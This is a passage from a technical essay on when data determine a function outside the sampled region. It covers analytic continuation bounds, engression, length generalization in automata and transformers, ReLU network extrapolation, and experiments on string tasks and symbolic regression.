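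The argument fails as soon as the values contain any error. Adding a millionth of x¹⁰⁰ to an analytic function changes it by at most a millionth between −1 and 1, but by 83 at 1.2. Adding a millionth of x²⁰⁰ changes it by almost 7 billion there. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that for any fixed accuracy on the interval and any chosen value at a point outside it, some polynomial stays within that accuracy of zero on the interval and takes the chosen value at the point. Approximate values of an analytic function on the interval therefore put no limit on its value elsewhere.

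A limit on the size of the function changes this. The limit has to hold over a region of the complex plane, which contains the ordinary number line and also numbers with an imaginary part. Suppose two candidate functions never exceed 1/2 in size anywhere in such a region, and differ by at most ε where the data lie. Trefethen proves that at any other point z of the region they differ by at most

ε^α(z),

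where the exponent α(z) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on z and the shapes of the two areas. If the data are accurate to d digits, they determine the function at z to about α(z)·d digits.

How quickly α falls depends on the shape of the region. If the data cover a disk of radius 1 and the function is bounded in a concentric disk of radius R, then α(z) = 1 − log|z|/log R. If R = 4 and the data are accurate to six digits, they determine the function to three digits at distance 2 from the centre and to no digits at distance 4.

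A long, narrow region is far worse. Trefethen considers a strip two units wide and endless in one direction, with data only across its closed end. Along the centre of the strip, the number of accurate digits falls by a factor of ten about every 1.5 units. At a distance of 2π, or about 6.3 units, it has fallen by a factor of 15,000, so getting 3 correct digits there requires data accurate to 45,000 digits, far more than any laboratory measurement provides. Weierstrass's chain of series needs even more accurate data because its rounding errors grow from one link to the next. Over the same distance, it reduces the number of accurate digits by a factor of about 26 million.

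### The oversampling threshold

Those results assume that the data cover every point of an interval or a disk. In *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, Demanet and Townsend (2016) analyse the case of finitely many samples, with N + 1 evenly spaced between −1 and 1, each of which may be wrong by up to ε.

Their assumption about the target has two parameters, ρ and Q. The target must continue analytically to an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1, and its absolute value there must not exceed Q. The parameter ρ is the sum of the ellipse's two semi-axes, so a larger ρ means the function continues further. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth along the number line, but it becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers i and −i, so its ρ must be less than 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The ellipse crosses the number line at (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, and extrapolation cannot go beyond that point.

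The method is to fit a polynomial by least squares, with a degree much lower than the number of samples. A higher degree captures more of the function but also magnifies the errors in the samples, and the best compromise is a degree of about log(Q/ε)/log ρ. Fitting a polynomial of that degree stably to evenly spaced samples requires

log(Q/ε)/log ρ < ½√N.

When this holds, the error at a point x beyond the interval is at most

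C · Q/(1 − r) · (ε/Q)^α, with r = (x + √(x² − 1))/ρ and α = −log r/log ρ,

where C depends on ρ and only weakly on ε. The number of samples does not appear in this bound. Once N is large enough to satisfy the condition, a finer grid does not improve it.

Suppose ρ is 2.4, Q is 1 and the samples are accurate to a millionth. The best degree is then about 15.8, and the condition holds once there are about 1,000 samples. At x = 1.2 the exponent α is 0.29, so the error is of order 0.018, or about 0.08 with the factor 1/(1 − r). The ellipse ends at x = 1.41. The table lists (ε/Q)^α at several points, without the other factors.

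| Largest error in a sample | Samples at the threshold | x = 1.05 | x = 1.2 | x = 1.3 | x = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | about 1,000 | 0.00014 | 0.018 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 10⁻¹² | about 4,000 | 0.00000002 | 0.00034 | 0.023 | 0.77 |

At 1.4, even the more accurate data add almost nothing to the assumption, which alone keeps the function between −1 and 1. In the middle of the range, at 1.2, reducing the error tenfold takes samples about 2,900 times as accurate.

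Below the threshold, more samples help. The corresponding factor at 1.2 is 0.28 with about 100 samples, 0.08 with about 400 and 0.018 with about 1,000. After that it stays at 0.018, even with a billion samples.

No method can avoid this. Demanet and Townsend construct a function that stays within ε of zero on the interval but departs from zero outside it as fast as their bound allows. Samples with errors of up to ε can be identical for this function and the zero function, so any method must do badly on at least one of them.

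The threshold depends on the kind of error. The bound allows for the worst possible pattern of errors, such as the mistakes a badly calibrated instrument repeats with every use. Demanet and Townsend warn against concluding that more samples are useless in general. If the errors are independent draws from a bell curve, least squares averages them out. The prediction error then gains an extra factor of 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, and the prediction outside the sampled region converges to the truth as N grows.

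Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar (2018), in *Stable Soft Extrapolation of Entire Functions*, make the stronger assumption that the function is analytic in the whole complex plane and that its size at z is at most e^(τ|z|). One application is sharpening a blurred image of a small object. The blur suppresses fine detail, but because the object is small, its spectrum is a function of this kind, and extending the spectrum beyond what the instrument passes recovers some of the detail. The function can be extended over a distance roughly proportional to (1/τ)·log(1/ε), so having samples accurate to twelve digits instead of six only about doubles that distance. Farther out, in what Batenkov and colleagues call the forbidden region, the samples contain essentially no information about the function.

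Samples can contradict a particular choice of ρ and Q. Every function in Demanet and Townsend's class is a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard wave-like family, and the coefficient of the n-th one is at most 2Qρ^(−n). If ρ is 2.4 and Q is 1, the tenth coefficient can be at most about 0.0003, so samples accurate to a millionth that show a tenth coefficient of 0.001 rule out that choice. But from about the sixteenth coefficient on, the limit is no larger than the errors in the samples, so they can miss a violation. For example, adding a millionth of x¹⁰⁰ to a function in the class breaks the assumption by a wide margin but changes each sample by no more than its possible error. Samples can never refute the broader claim that the target is analytic for some ρ and Q, because a polynomial, which is always analytic, can pass through any finite set of samples.

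### Limits on the derivatives

Statisticians often prefer not to commit to a formula or to behaviour in the complex plane. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) instead choose an order q and assume that, in every direction, the target's q-th derivative outside the sampled region stays between its smallest and largest values inside.

Taylor's theorem turns this into limits on the target. When q is 1, the target's value at a new point x is at least its value at any sampled point x₀ plus the smallest slope times the distance between them, and at most its value at x₀ plus the largest slope times that distance. Each sampled point gives a valid pair of limits, so the method keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

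Suppose readings show that a spring's length is 10 + 2x + 0.01x² centimetres under every load x from 0 to 10 kilograms. Over that range, the slope rises from 2 to 2.2 centimetres per kilogram, and the length reaches 31 centimetres. With q equal to 1, the slope must stay between 2 and 2.2, so the length at 15 kilograms must lie between 41 and 42 centimetres. With q equal to 2, the second derivative must stay at 0.02, so the length at 15 kilograms must be exactly 42.25 centimetres. These answers are incompatible, although each follows from complete knowledge of the spring up to 10 kilograms and an assumption that sounds reasonable.

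Data from inside the region cannot decide between values of q. The assumption compares the derivative outside with whatever extremes it reaches inside, so those data agree with the assumption for every q. More data do help to estimate the limits, which depend only on the target's values inside the region. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that their estimates converge to the true limits as the sample grows. However, a gap remains between the true limits unless the derivative is constant, as it is for a straight line with q equal to 1.

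The width of that gap still shows where the data don't settle the answer. Pfister and Bühlmann divide it by the standard deviation of the noise to score how much extrapolation a prediction involves. The score depends on the target as well as on distance from the data. If the target depends only on the first input, for example, the gap stays the same when the other inputs move far from the data. They also prove that, as a single guess, the midpoint between the limits has the smallest worst-case squared error.

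One of their examples compares two simulated datasets. A straight line fitted both well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30. Outside the sampled region, the line still predicted well for one dataset but badly for the other, whose true curve bent there. Intervals based on the derivative limits stayed narrow for the straight dataset and widened for the curved one.

If the target is periodic, samples can determine it much further from the sampled region. For example, if it repeats every 24 hours, dense samples from one full day determine it for all time. But samples from one day cannot test whether it repeats, and samples from two days can test only one repetition.

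### Noise that reaches past the boundary

Random errors have so far been a nuisance, but they can also carry information about the target outside the region. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, distinguish two places where noise can enter. In the usual model, the response is

Y = g(X) + η,

where g is the target, X is the input and η is the noise. In theirs it is

Y = g(X + η).

Suppose the weights in the spring experiment are labelled inaccurately. A weight marked 10 kilograms may weigh anything between 9 and 11, and the spring's length depends on the actual weight. Some readings labelled 10 kilograms then show what the spring does at 11 kilograms, although nobody knows in advance which ones.

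The distribution of the readings supplies the missing information if the length always increases with the load and the label errors have a median of zero and the same distribution at every label. The median reading at each label is then the true length under that weight. Suppose a tenth of the readings at the 8-kilogram label are longer than the median reading at 8.6 kilograms. Then a tenth of the label errors exceed 0.6 kilograms, so the length that a tenth of the readings at the 10-kilogram label exceed is the true length under 10.6 kilograms.

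Shen and Meinshausen prove that with unlimited data this kind of reasoning recovers a nonlinear g up to x_max + η_max, the largest label plus the largest label error. In the example, that is 11 kilograms. Their method, engression, fits the whole distribution of responses at each input, using a neural network that takes random numbers as an extra input. A method that fits only the average or the median discards the information needed for this reasoning.

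They measure the gain by extrapolation uncertainty, the most that two functions can disagree at distance δ outside the sampled region if they agree everywhere inside it. For straight lines it is zero. For functions whose slope never exceeds L in size it is 2Lδ, which gives the 30-centimetre range for the spring at 15 kilograms when L is 3. For functions known only to be increasing, it is infinite. If the slope lies between 0 and L, an ordinary median fit has an uncertainty of Lδ, while engression has L(δ − η_max), or zero when δ is less than η_max. For the spring with inaccurate labels, engression reduces the uncertainty at 15 kilograms from 15 centimetres to 12.

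Larger noise extends the data's reach, and with unlimited noise the theorem covers the whole line. But a finite sample contains only finite errors. If the label errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, the largest of 1,000 errors is typically about 3.2 kilograms and the largest of a million about 4.9. Sampling a thousand times as densely at the boundary therefore extends the data's reach by less than 2 kilograms.

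Ordinary regression cannot determine a quadratic from readings at only two different inputs, however many readings it has at each. According to the paper, engression can if the noise enters before the nonlinearity, although halving the error in the coefficients takes up to eight times as much data.

Data from inside the region can provide evidence against this assumption. If the noise enters before a curved g, the readings scatter more widely where g is steep, while noise added afterwards gives the same scatter everywhere. Shen and Meinshausen also consider the two-input problem when the assumption is false and the noise enters afterwards. Engression then converges to a straight line, which they consider a useful fallback. But the line is wrong whenever the target is curved, and no amount of data corrects it. Beyond x_max + η_max, the readings give no information about g even if the assumption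 holds.

### Combining inputs that never occurred together

With several inputs, a new combination can lie outside the support even though every input has a familiar value. Suppose an experimenter varies the weight on the spring at 20 degrees, and varies the temperature with no weight on it. If weight and temperature have separate effects that simply add up, then for a weight w and a temperature t,

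f(w, t) = f(w, 20) + f(0, t) − f(0, 20).

If the effects of weight and temperature add, dense readings along these two lines settle the whole rectangle of combinations. But the readings cannot show whether the effects add. If cold makes the steel stiffer, the length might contain an extra term such as 0.01·w·(t − 20), which is zero in every reading the experimenter took. A single reading at 10 kilograms and 5 degrees would reveal it.

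Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, try to learn such interactions from data in which only one input varies at a time. Their model adds functions of a weighted sum of the inputs to the separate effects and, like engression, puts noise inside those functions. The noise pushes the weighted sum beyond the values that one input alone can produce, so the readings contain some information about the inputs' joint effect. The theorem states that if two models in their class match on all the one-at-a-time data, they also agree on every combination of inputs within the sampled ranges.

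The functions in the class must be analytic, each interaction must be a sum of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, and the noise must be unlimited in size. The noise must also enter different interactions in sufficiently different ways. Otherwise, two models with different interactions can match on all the training data, and no one can tell from the data which one is right.

Šola and colleagues tested the method on two collections of cancer-drug experiments, training on single drugs and predicting the effects of combinations. On one collection, with 11,856 single-drug measurements and 358,560 combinations, the mean squared error was 1.05, compared with 1.68 for a network that assumed additive effects. On the other, the additive network did better, with an error of 0.73 against 0.82. Errors are scaled so that 1 equals the variance of the single-drug responses, so neither model predicted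 the combinations precisely. It also took the combination data to tell which model did better on each collection.

Netanyahu and colleagues use a similar idea for a single input that goes out of range. They describe a new input as a familiar input plus a familiar difference. For example, a load of 15 kilograms is outside a region that ends at 10, but it equals 7.5 plus 7.5. The data include a load of 7.5 kilograms and pairs of loads that differ by 7.5 kilograms, but not this combination of the two.

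This helps if the target has the right structure. They assume that it can be written as

f(x′ + Δ) = u₁(Δ)·v₁(x′) + … + u_p(Δ)·v_p(x′),

with a small number p of terms, where x′ is the familiar input and Δ the difference. An exponential needs one term, a straight line or a sine wave two, and a cubic four. One can picture a table with a row for each x′ and a column for each Δ, in which the entries for sums above 10 are missing. When p is 1, a missing entry follows from three known ones by proportion, so that f(15) = f(7.5)²/f(0). With more terms, larger blocks of known entries do the same work.

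The theorem of Netanyahu and colleagues bounds the error on new combinations by a constant times the training error, as long as the known blocks are well covered and contain enough variation. The constant is

κ²·(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴),

where κ measures how thinly the training data cover the blocks, M is the largest size of the target and σ² measures the variation in the known block. If κ is 2, M is 1 and σ² is 0.5, the constant is about 1,000, and a mean squared training error of a millionth guarantees at most about a thousandth outside. Here more data inside drive the error outside to zero, provided that they drive the training error to zero and the learner uses the same structure.

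The known part of the table can refute a claim about p. If the entries for sums up to 10 fit no two-term formula, then p is not 2. But those entries cannot confirm that the missing ones follow the same formula. The two springs produce identical tables up to 10 kilograms, but only the straight one continues the pattern beyond that.

### Symmetry and irrelevant features

A symmetry is a change to the input that has a known effect on the output, often no effect at all. If f(−x) = f(x), samples between 0 and 10 also settle the function between −10 and 0. Samples from a region settle the function at every input the symmetry can reach from that region, but give no information about other inputs. Netanyahu and colleagues cite two examples from machine learning. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, suit tasks in which a familiar pattern appears in a new position.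 For three-dimensional shapes, designers can build in the rule that rotating the object rotates the output in the same way, so the network can handle orientations that never occurred in training.

The data can reveal a false symmetry only if they contain inputs that the symmetry maps to each other. For example, someone might assume that turning a picture upside down never changes the correct answer. A training set of handwritten digits that includes both 6s and 9s would reveal the mistake, but with only 1s and 6s, no one would notice it until a 9 appeared.

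Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, make a related assumption about images. They suppose that two sets of hidden variables produce each image. One set determines the correct label, and its values in new images have all occurred in training. The other set, which includes background and camera angle, may take entirely new values but has no effect on the label.

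The hard part is recovering the first set from the pixels. Kong and colleagues prove that this is possible in two situations. If the change affects only a limited part of the image, the first set can be recovered however extreme the change is, so a cow remains recognisable on the surface of the moon. If the change can affect every pixel, as a new camera angle does, it must be moderate and the classes must look different enough from one another, since a cat seen from behind may look too much like some other animal.

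Training images often cannot show that this assumption is false. If every cow in the data stands on grass and no other animal does, the rules "cow" and "animal on grass" fit the labels equally well. A single photograph of a sheep on grass would distinguish them, but it would extend the data to a new kind of case rather than add more examples of the kinds already sampled.

### Rules for strings of any length

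Many learning systems take strings of symbols, such as digits, words or program code. Developers can train only on strings up to some length, so every longer string lies outside the sampled region. Theorists ask when training on short strings determines the correct answers at all lengths, which is called length generalization.

Finite automata are the simplest rules for which this question has a firm answer. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, is always in one of a fixed number of states, and answers yes or no depending on the state it ends in. For example, two states are enough to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) consider a learner that knows the correct answer for every string up to some length and returns the simplest rule that fits. They show that if the target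 is an automaton with n states, knowing the answers up to length 2n − 2 is enough for the learner's rule to be correct on strings of every length.

The returned automaton also has at most n states, since the target fits the data, so the two automata have at most 2n states in total. We can group the states that lead to the same answers on every continuation of up to k symbols. When k is 0 there are at most two groups, one for yes and one for no. Each increase in k either splits some group or changes nothing, and once an increase changes nothing, no later one does either. Since there can be at most 2n groups, the splitting ends by k = 2n − 2. Two automata that give the same answers on all strings up to that length therefore give the same answers on all strings.

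For the rule about even numbers of ones, n is 2, so the seven strings of length 0, 1 and 2 determine the answer even for strings of a million digits. For an automaton with ten states, the 524,287 strings of length 18 or less are enough. This is a logical proof, the strongest grade of certainty, and it covers infinitely many inputs outside the data.

Whether the samples settle the rest depends on the number of states. Another automaton could follow the same rule up to length 100 and give the opposite answer to every longer string, but it would need about 200 states to keep count of the length. The data could refute the assumption of ten states if no automaton that small fitted them. But the strings up to length 18 fit the two-state rule perfectly, so they give no evidence of a change after length 100.

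For richer kinds of rule, a sufficient training length can exist that no one can calculate. Context-free grammars are sets of rewriting rules that can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. With a fixed alphabet, there are only finitely many different grammars of any given size, and for any two that disagree, there is a shortest string on which they differ. The length of the longest such string is enough for every target of that size. But no program can compute this length from the size. If one could, we could decide whether any two grammars describe the same strings by comparing them up to that length, and logicians proved in the early 1960s that no program can decide this for all grammars. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a computable training length exists for a class of rules exactly when a program can decide whether any two rules in the class agree everywhere.

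Transformers, the networks behind current language models, raise the same problem. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang and colleagues (2024) study an idealised learner that fits all strings up to a given length and prefers simple transformers. They prove that, for a certain class of target functions, once the training strings are long enough, the learner is also right on strings up to twice as long. The theorem gives no bound on how long the training strings must be, so it provides certainty only in the limit.

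To find such lengths, theorists use a small programming language called C-RASP, whose programs resemble what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program counts how often certain conditions have held so far in a string and compares the counts, for instance to check whether the string contains more a's than b's. For programs with one layer of counting, Chen and colleagues obtain a training length that grows at most with the square of the program's numerical precision. They also give a bound for a restricted class of two-layer programs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) that no computable bound exists for two-layer programs in general.

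The obstacle is that two layers of counting are enough to check a multiplication. One layer can check that a string consists of equal blocks, and the other can check that this held throughout the string, so that the total length of the blocks is their number times their size. A program can therefore accept exactly the strings that spell out a whole-number solution to a given equation. For example, the smallest solution to x² − 61y² = 1 with x and y greater than zero has x = 1,766,319,049, so a string that spells out x² by repeating a symbol has more than 3 quintillion symbols. The program rejects every shorter string, as would a program that rejects all strings. A learner that prefers simple rules will choose the program that rejects all strings, and no training string of feasible length will contradict it. Some equations have no solution, and no general method can tell which.

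## What do neural networks do beyond their data?

The theorems on string length describe idealised learners that return the simplest rule that fits the data. A real network returns the function its training procedure reaches, usually by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the parameters to reduce the training error. When experimenters know the target function, they can compare it with the learned function outside the sampled region and check whether more data brings the two closer.

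### Straight lines along every ray

ReLU networks are the best-understood case. Suppose we start at the origin and move outwards in a fixed direction v, so that the input at distance t is tv. A unit in the first layer with weights w and a constant b receives

t(w·v) + b.

This is a straight line in t, so it crosses zero, where a ReLU unit switches on or off, at most once. After the crossing, the unit either stays off for good or rises at the constant rate w·v. The network has finitely many units, so there is a last crossing. Beyond it, the output of a network with one hidden layer is

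f(tv) = c + t·Σ a(w·v),

where the sum runs over the units that are on, a is the weight the output gives to each of them, and c doesn't depend on t. In a deeper network, each layer eventually passes straight lines to the next, so the argument repeats layer by layer.

This proof about the learned function holds for any ReLU network, trained or not, but the last crossing could be very far away. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove a sharper result for networks with one hidden layer, infinitely many units and very small training steps. At distance t along a ray, the slope differs from its final value by at most an amount of order 1/t. Roughly speaking, the units that have not yet crossed at that distance are those whose weights are almost perpendicular to the ray, and their share shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

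In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. Such a network can match a target far from the data only if the target is also nearly straight along every ray from the origin. The networks did well on linear targets but failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They needed suitable training settings to match the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which bends at the origin but is straight along each ray.

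### When more data leads to the right line

A ReLU network can extrapolate wrongly even when the target function is linear. The functions x and |x| are equal for all positive inputs, so no number of positive examples can distinguish them. Two units can compute either function exactly, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A straight line fitted by least squares doesn't have this problem, because |x| is not a straight line.

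Xu and colleagues give a condition that rules out such cases. The support of the training distribution must contain a connected set with a point in every direction from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. If the target is linear, the learned function then converges to it at every input, however distant, as the number of examples grows. Denser sampling therefore determines the function everywhere in this case, but only in the limit of infinite data and under the same idealised training. If the examples are carefully chosen, two per input variable are enough, one in each of a set of perpendicular directions and one opposite each of these.

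The experimental results matched the theorem. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant or restricted some inputs to negative values, the errors outside the data were much larger.

For a nonlinear target, designers can sometimes build the nonlinear part into the network. For example, a standard method for finding the shortest route on a road map repeatedly updates each town's distance from the start. It adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting road, then takes the smallest sum. The designer has to know that the problem calls for a minimum, but with that step built in, the trained part only has to learn an addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks with suitable built-in steps predicted well on graphs larger than any in training, and on graphs with unfamiliar road lengths.

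### Three networks fitted to x²

Rocha and colleagues trained three networks on x² between −3 and 3, then evaluated them between −6 and 6. Each network had one hidden layer of 64 units and used a different kind of unit. All three fitted the training range almost exactly but diverged from the curve just outside it.

The ReLU network continued in a straight line with a slope of about 6, which is the slope of x² at 3. Even a network that had learned the curve perfectly up to that point and then followed its tangent, 6x − 9, would be too low by

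x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)².

A network that follows the tangent at x = 3 has an error of 9 at x = 6 and of 38,809 at x = 200. More samples below 3 can bring the network's last piece closer to this tangent, but that piece remains a straight line.

A sigmoid unit's output rises from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends, so a network of these units levels off too. One such network's outputs settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, while the value at the edge of the training range was 9. The levels depend on which units remain active at each end.

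GELU units, smooth relatives of ReLU units, are standard in transformers. A single GELU unit grows on one side and fades to zero on the other. The GELU network grew on both sides because 34 of its 64 units had positive input weights and grew to the right, while the other 30 grew to the left. At 200 and −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the true value is 40,000. Across five widths and three random starts, 14 of 15 networks grew on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights and flattened out on the left. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network was the closest of the three to the true curve, so a test over that range would not have shown how wrong it was at 200.

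For comparison, Rocha and colleagues trained a ReLU network on |x| over an interval that includes zero. The network recovered the function and extrapolated with essentially no error. ReLU networks can therefore extrapolate, despite the failure on x², but success depends on whether the network can represent the target exactly and whether the data include every place where the target bends. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data cover only three of them, it does not produce the other forty-seven.

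### Does only an exact representation extrapolate?

Rocha and colleagues draw a much wider conclusion from cases like these. They claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation is "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that produced the data. This means that the representation's parts and operations correspond to the mechanism's on every admissible input, so the agreement doesn't depend on the model having been fitted to a particular region.

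The criterion applies to what the system uses to make a prediction, regardless of how it was found. One method that meets the criterion uses gradient descent to search for a logical rule, then discards the network and keeps the rule. After training on the integers from 0 to 6, the rule worked on integers of any size. Rocha and colleagues also say that a result in a mixed system inherits the limits of every fitted component used to produce it, but not those of other components.

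They say that refuting the claim would require a continuous system, with no thresholds on its outputs, that matches the target exactly and continues to do so under an adversarially chosen shift. That test is very demanding and makes the claim nearly true by definition, because a system that returns exactly the right output on every admissible input is computing the target, whatever its internal parts look like.

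If "generalises" means predicting with a small error, the claim is false. The polynomials that Demanet and Townsend fit to analytic functions have a proven error bound some way beyond the sampled interval, even though they do not equal those functions. Rocha and colleagues also accept an exception, which is that a sigmoid network can stay close to the target if both level off, without having learned anything about the region outside. Even a trained network's version of |x| is only nearly exact. If its slope were wrong by a millionth, its prediction would be wrong by 1 at a distance of a million.

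An exact representation isn't sufficient either, because it can represent the wrong function. Both formulas for the two springs are exact, and we cannot tell from readings up to 10 kilograms which one applies. The claim is more useful as a guide to how errors grow with distance. A fitted approximation can stay accurate for some distance beyond the data, but it usually becomes inaccurate farther out unless the network's form matches the target's.

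### Drift towards a constant

Networks that process photographs often behave differently from the small networks fitted to x². Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, including blurred photographs, sketches of familiar objects, and skin images from patients in other countries. As the difference grew, the predictions moved towards a constant.

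The constant was close to the best prediction a model can make without using its input. This is the average training output for squared error, and a probability of 10 per cent for each class for a classifier with ten equally common classes. To measure how unfamiliar the new inputs were, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell them from the training inputs. The more confidently it did so, the closer the networks' predictions were to the constant. The pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

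Kang and colleagues trace the drift to how the layers process signals. Each layer multiplies the incoming signal by its weights and adds constants called biases. Training aligns the weights with the few directions that signals from the training inputs take. Signals from unfamiliar inputs point partly in other directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until little remains except the biases. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was indeed close to the best constant.

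The drift seems to contradict the straight lines of Xu and colleagues. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to features such as normalisation layers and outputs that must be probabilities, which the networks fitted to x² lacked. That can't be the full explanation, because some of Kang's networks predicted unbounded quantities and still drifted towards the constant. The kind of shift also matters. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a noisy or redrawn photograph differs from the training images mainly in its direction from the origin, not its distance. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis also keeps all inputs within a distance of 1 of the origin. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every input by a thousand multiplies the output by exactly a thousand. Such a network can therefore respond weakly in an unfamiliar direction and still follow a straight line along it.

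A larger training set determines the constant more precisely, but it remains wrong for most individual inputs. The constant is predictable, though, so designers can use it. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that falls back on averages abstains. As the images became noisier, these networks abstained more often, while ordinary classifiers never abstained.

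This tendency has known exceptions. Images altered deliberately to fool a network produced stronger internal signals and pushed its predictions away from the constant. When networks estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the photographs moved the predictions towards the constant, but speckled noise made them higher, possibly because the specks resembled wrinkles. The evidence from one dataset of product reviews is also weaker than it looks. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about those anyway.

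### Unlimited short strings, and tests on long ones

Experiments on strings can test the effect of more data directly, because a program can generate as many correct examples as needed. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, generating new training strings throughout. The training strings had 1 to 40 symbols, and the test strings had 41 to 500.

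The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such tasks by the kind of memory they need. The simplest need only a fixed number of states. Others need a stack, from which only the top item can be read, and harder ones need a tape that can be read and written anywhere. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and carries a state of fixed size. An LSTM is a more elaborate RNN that can also learn to count. A transformer processes the whole string at once. Delétang and colleagues also gave some RNNs a stack or a tape.

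The table lists the percentage of correct symbols on the longer strings for the best of ten random starts. Guessing scores 50, except in sorting, where it scores 20. Delétang and colleagues count 90 or more as success.

| Task | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | RNN with stack | RNN with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the number of b's is even | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
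| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Sort symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

The first task is the even-number rule, which a learner that picks the smallest automaton can identify from seven short strings. The transformer trained on an unlimited supply of strings of up to 40 symbols but did little better than guessing on longer ones. Delétang and colleagues report that in such cases no amount of extra data or training helped, even though the networks could fit the training strings perfectly.

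Delétang and colleagues suspect that the transformers failed because of how they represent position. A transformer needs an added code for each symbol's position, and positions beyond 40 produce codes that never occurred in training. When the task was to reverse a string, the first layer's signals for strings of length 50 resembled those for length 40, but those for length 150 were completely different. The researchers tried five coding schemes, and none solved the problem.

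The RNN's perfect score on the first task bears on the claim about exact representations, because gradient descent found the rule from examples without anyone programming it in. The network's internal states fell into four clusters, which recorded the answer so far and the last symbol read. Rocha and colleagues could reply that the network had found the exact rule, and that random strings of up to 500 symbols are not an adversarial test. Even so, with a suitable design, ordinary training was enough to find a rule that works far beyond the data.

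The failures are less conclusive than the successes, since other parameters or another training method might have worked. The successes do not cover every length either. On some tasks that a network had solved, accuracy fell slightly as the strings grew, because small numerical errors accumulated.

### New behaviour and new structure

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) describe later work by Zhou and colleagues that partly explains these results. On that account, transformers handle longer strings only if the rule that works at every length is simpler for them than a shortcut tied to particular positions. Voigt and colleagues then use short formulas instead of strings to ask whether the kind of novelty also matters.

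Voigt and colleagues generated all formulas in one variable with up to six operations, such as addition, division, sines and logarithms, and kept about 7 million. A transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs from a hidden formula and had to write a formula that reproduced them all. The researchers placed the formulas on two maps, one based on the shape of each formula's graph and one on its written structure. For each map, they trained on formulas from the central 80 per cent, then tested on new formulas from the centre and from the outer 20 per cent.

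On the map of graph shapes, the transformers solved 13.1 per cent of the problems at the first attempt both inside and outside the training region. On the map of written structures, they solved 18.8 per cent inside and 13.0 per cent outside. Larger networks with more computing power did better everywhere. Their success on new graph shapes rose along with their success on familiar ones, but the gap between familiar and new written structures persisted and even widened.

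A formula whose graph is unlike any in the training data may still be built from familiar pieces in familiar arrangements, so it can be outside the sampled region when judged by its graph but inside it when judged by its structure. Among formulas outside the training distribution, those the transformers solved tended to be closer to some training formula than those they failed on.

The experiment varied the size of the networks but not the number of examples, so we can't tell from it whether more examples would have closed the gap. A second set of tests, in which each training set contained a million formulas, showed how much the choice of examples matters. Networks trained on a wide spread of graph shapes solved 30.5 per cent of new problems chosen in the same way, but only 9.9 and 10.6 per cent of problems chosen in two other ways. Networks trained on formulas that varied in both shape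 and structure solved about 19 per cent of each of the three kinds. These transformers had at most eight layers and could not reason in steps before answering, so the percentages are weak evidence about large commercial systems.

### When more data makes the prediction worse

Extra data can even do harm when the true function is outside the range of functions the system has learned. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained a transformer on many small datasets, each with points from either a sine wave or a straight line. It then had to predict further points in new datasets without any change to its parameters. It could continue a slightly sloping wave, though none appeared in training, because its predictions were averages of the waves and lines it had learned.

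Müller and colleagues argue that the transformer approximates Bayes' rule over the kinds of curve in its training data. They show that even the exact Bayesian prediction gets worse with more points from a sloping wave, because the evidence increasingly favours whichever familiar curve is closest. They illustrate this with a fair coin and a learner that considers only a 30 per cent or a 60 per cent chance of heads, both equally likely at the start. After five heads in ten tosses, the learner correctly gives heads a probability of 0.50. After fifty heads in a hundred tosses, it favours the 60 per cent chance by about 800 to 1 and gives heads a probability of 0.60.

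### Filling in an arithmetic table

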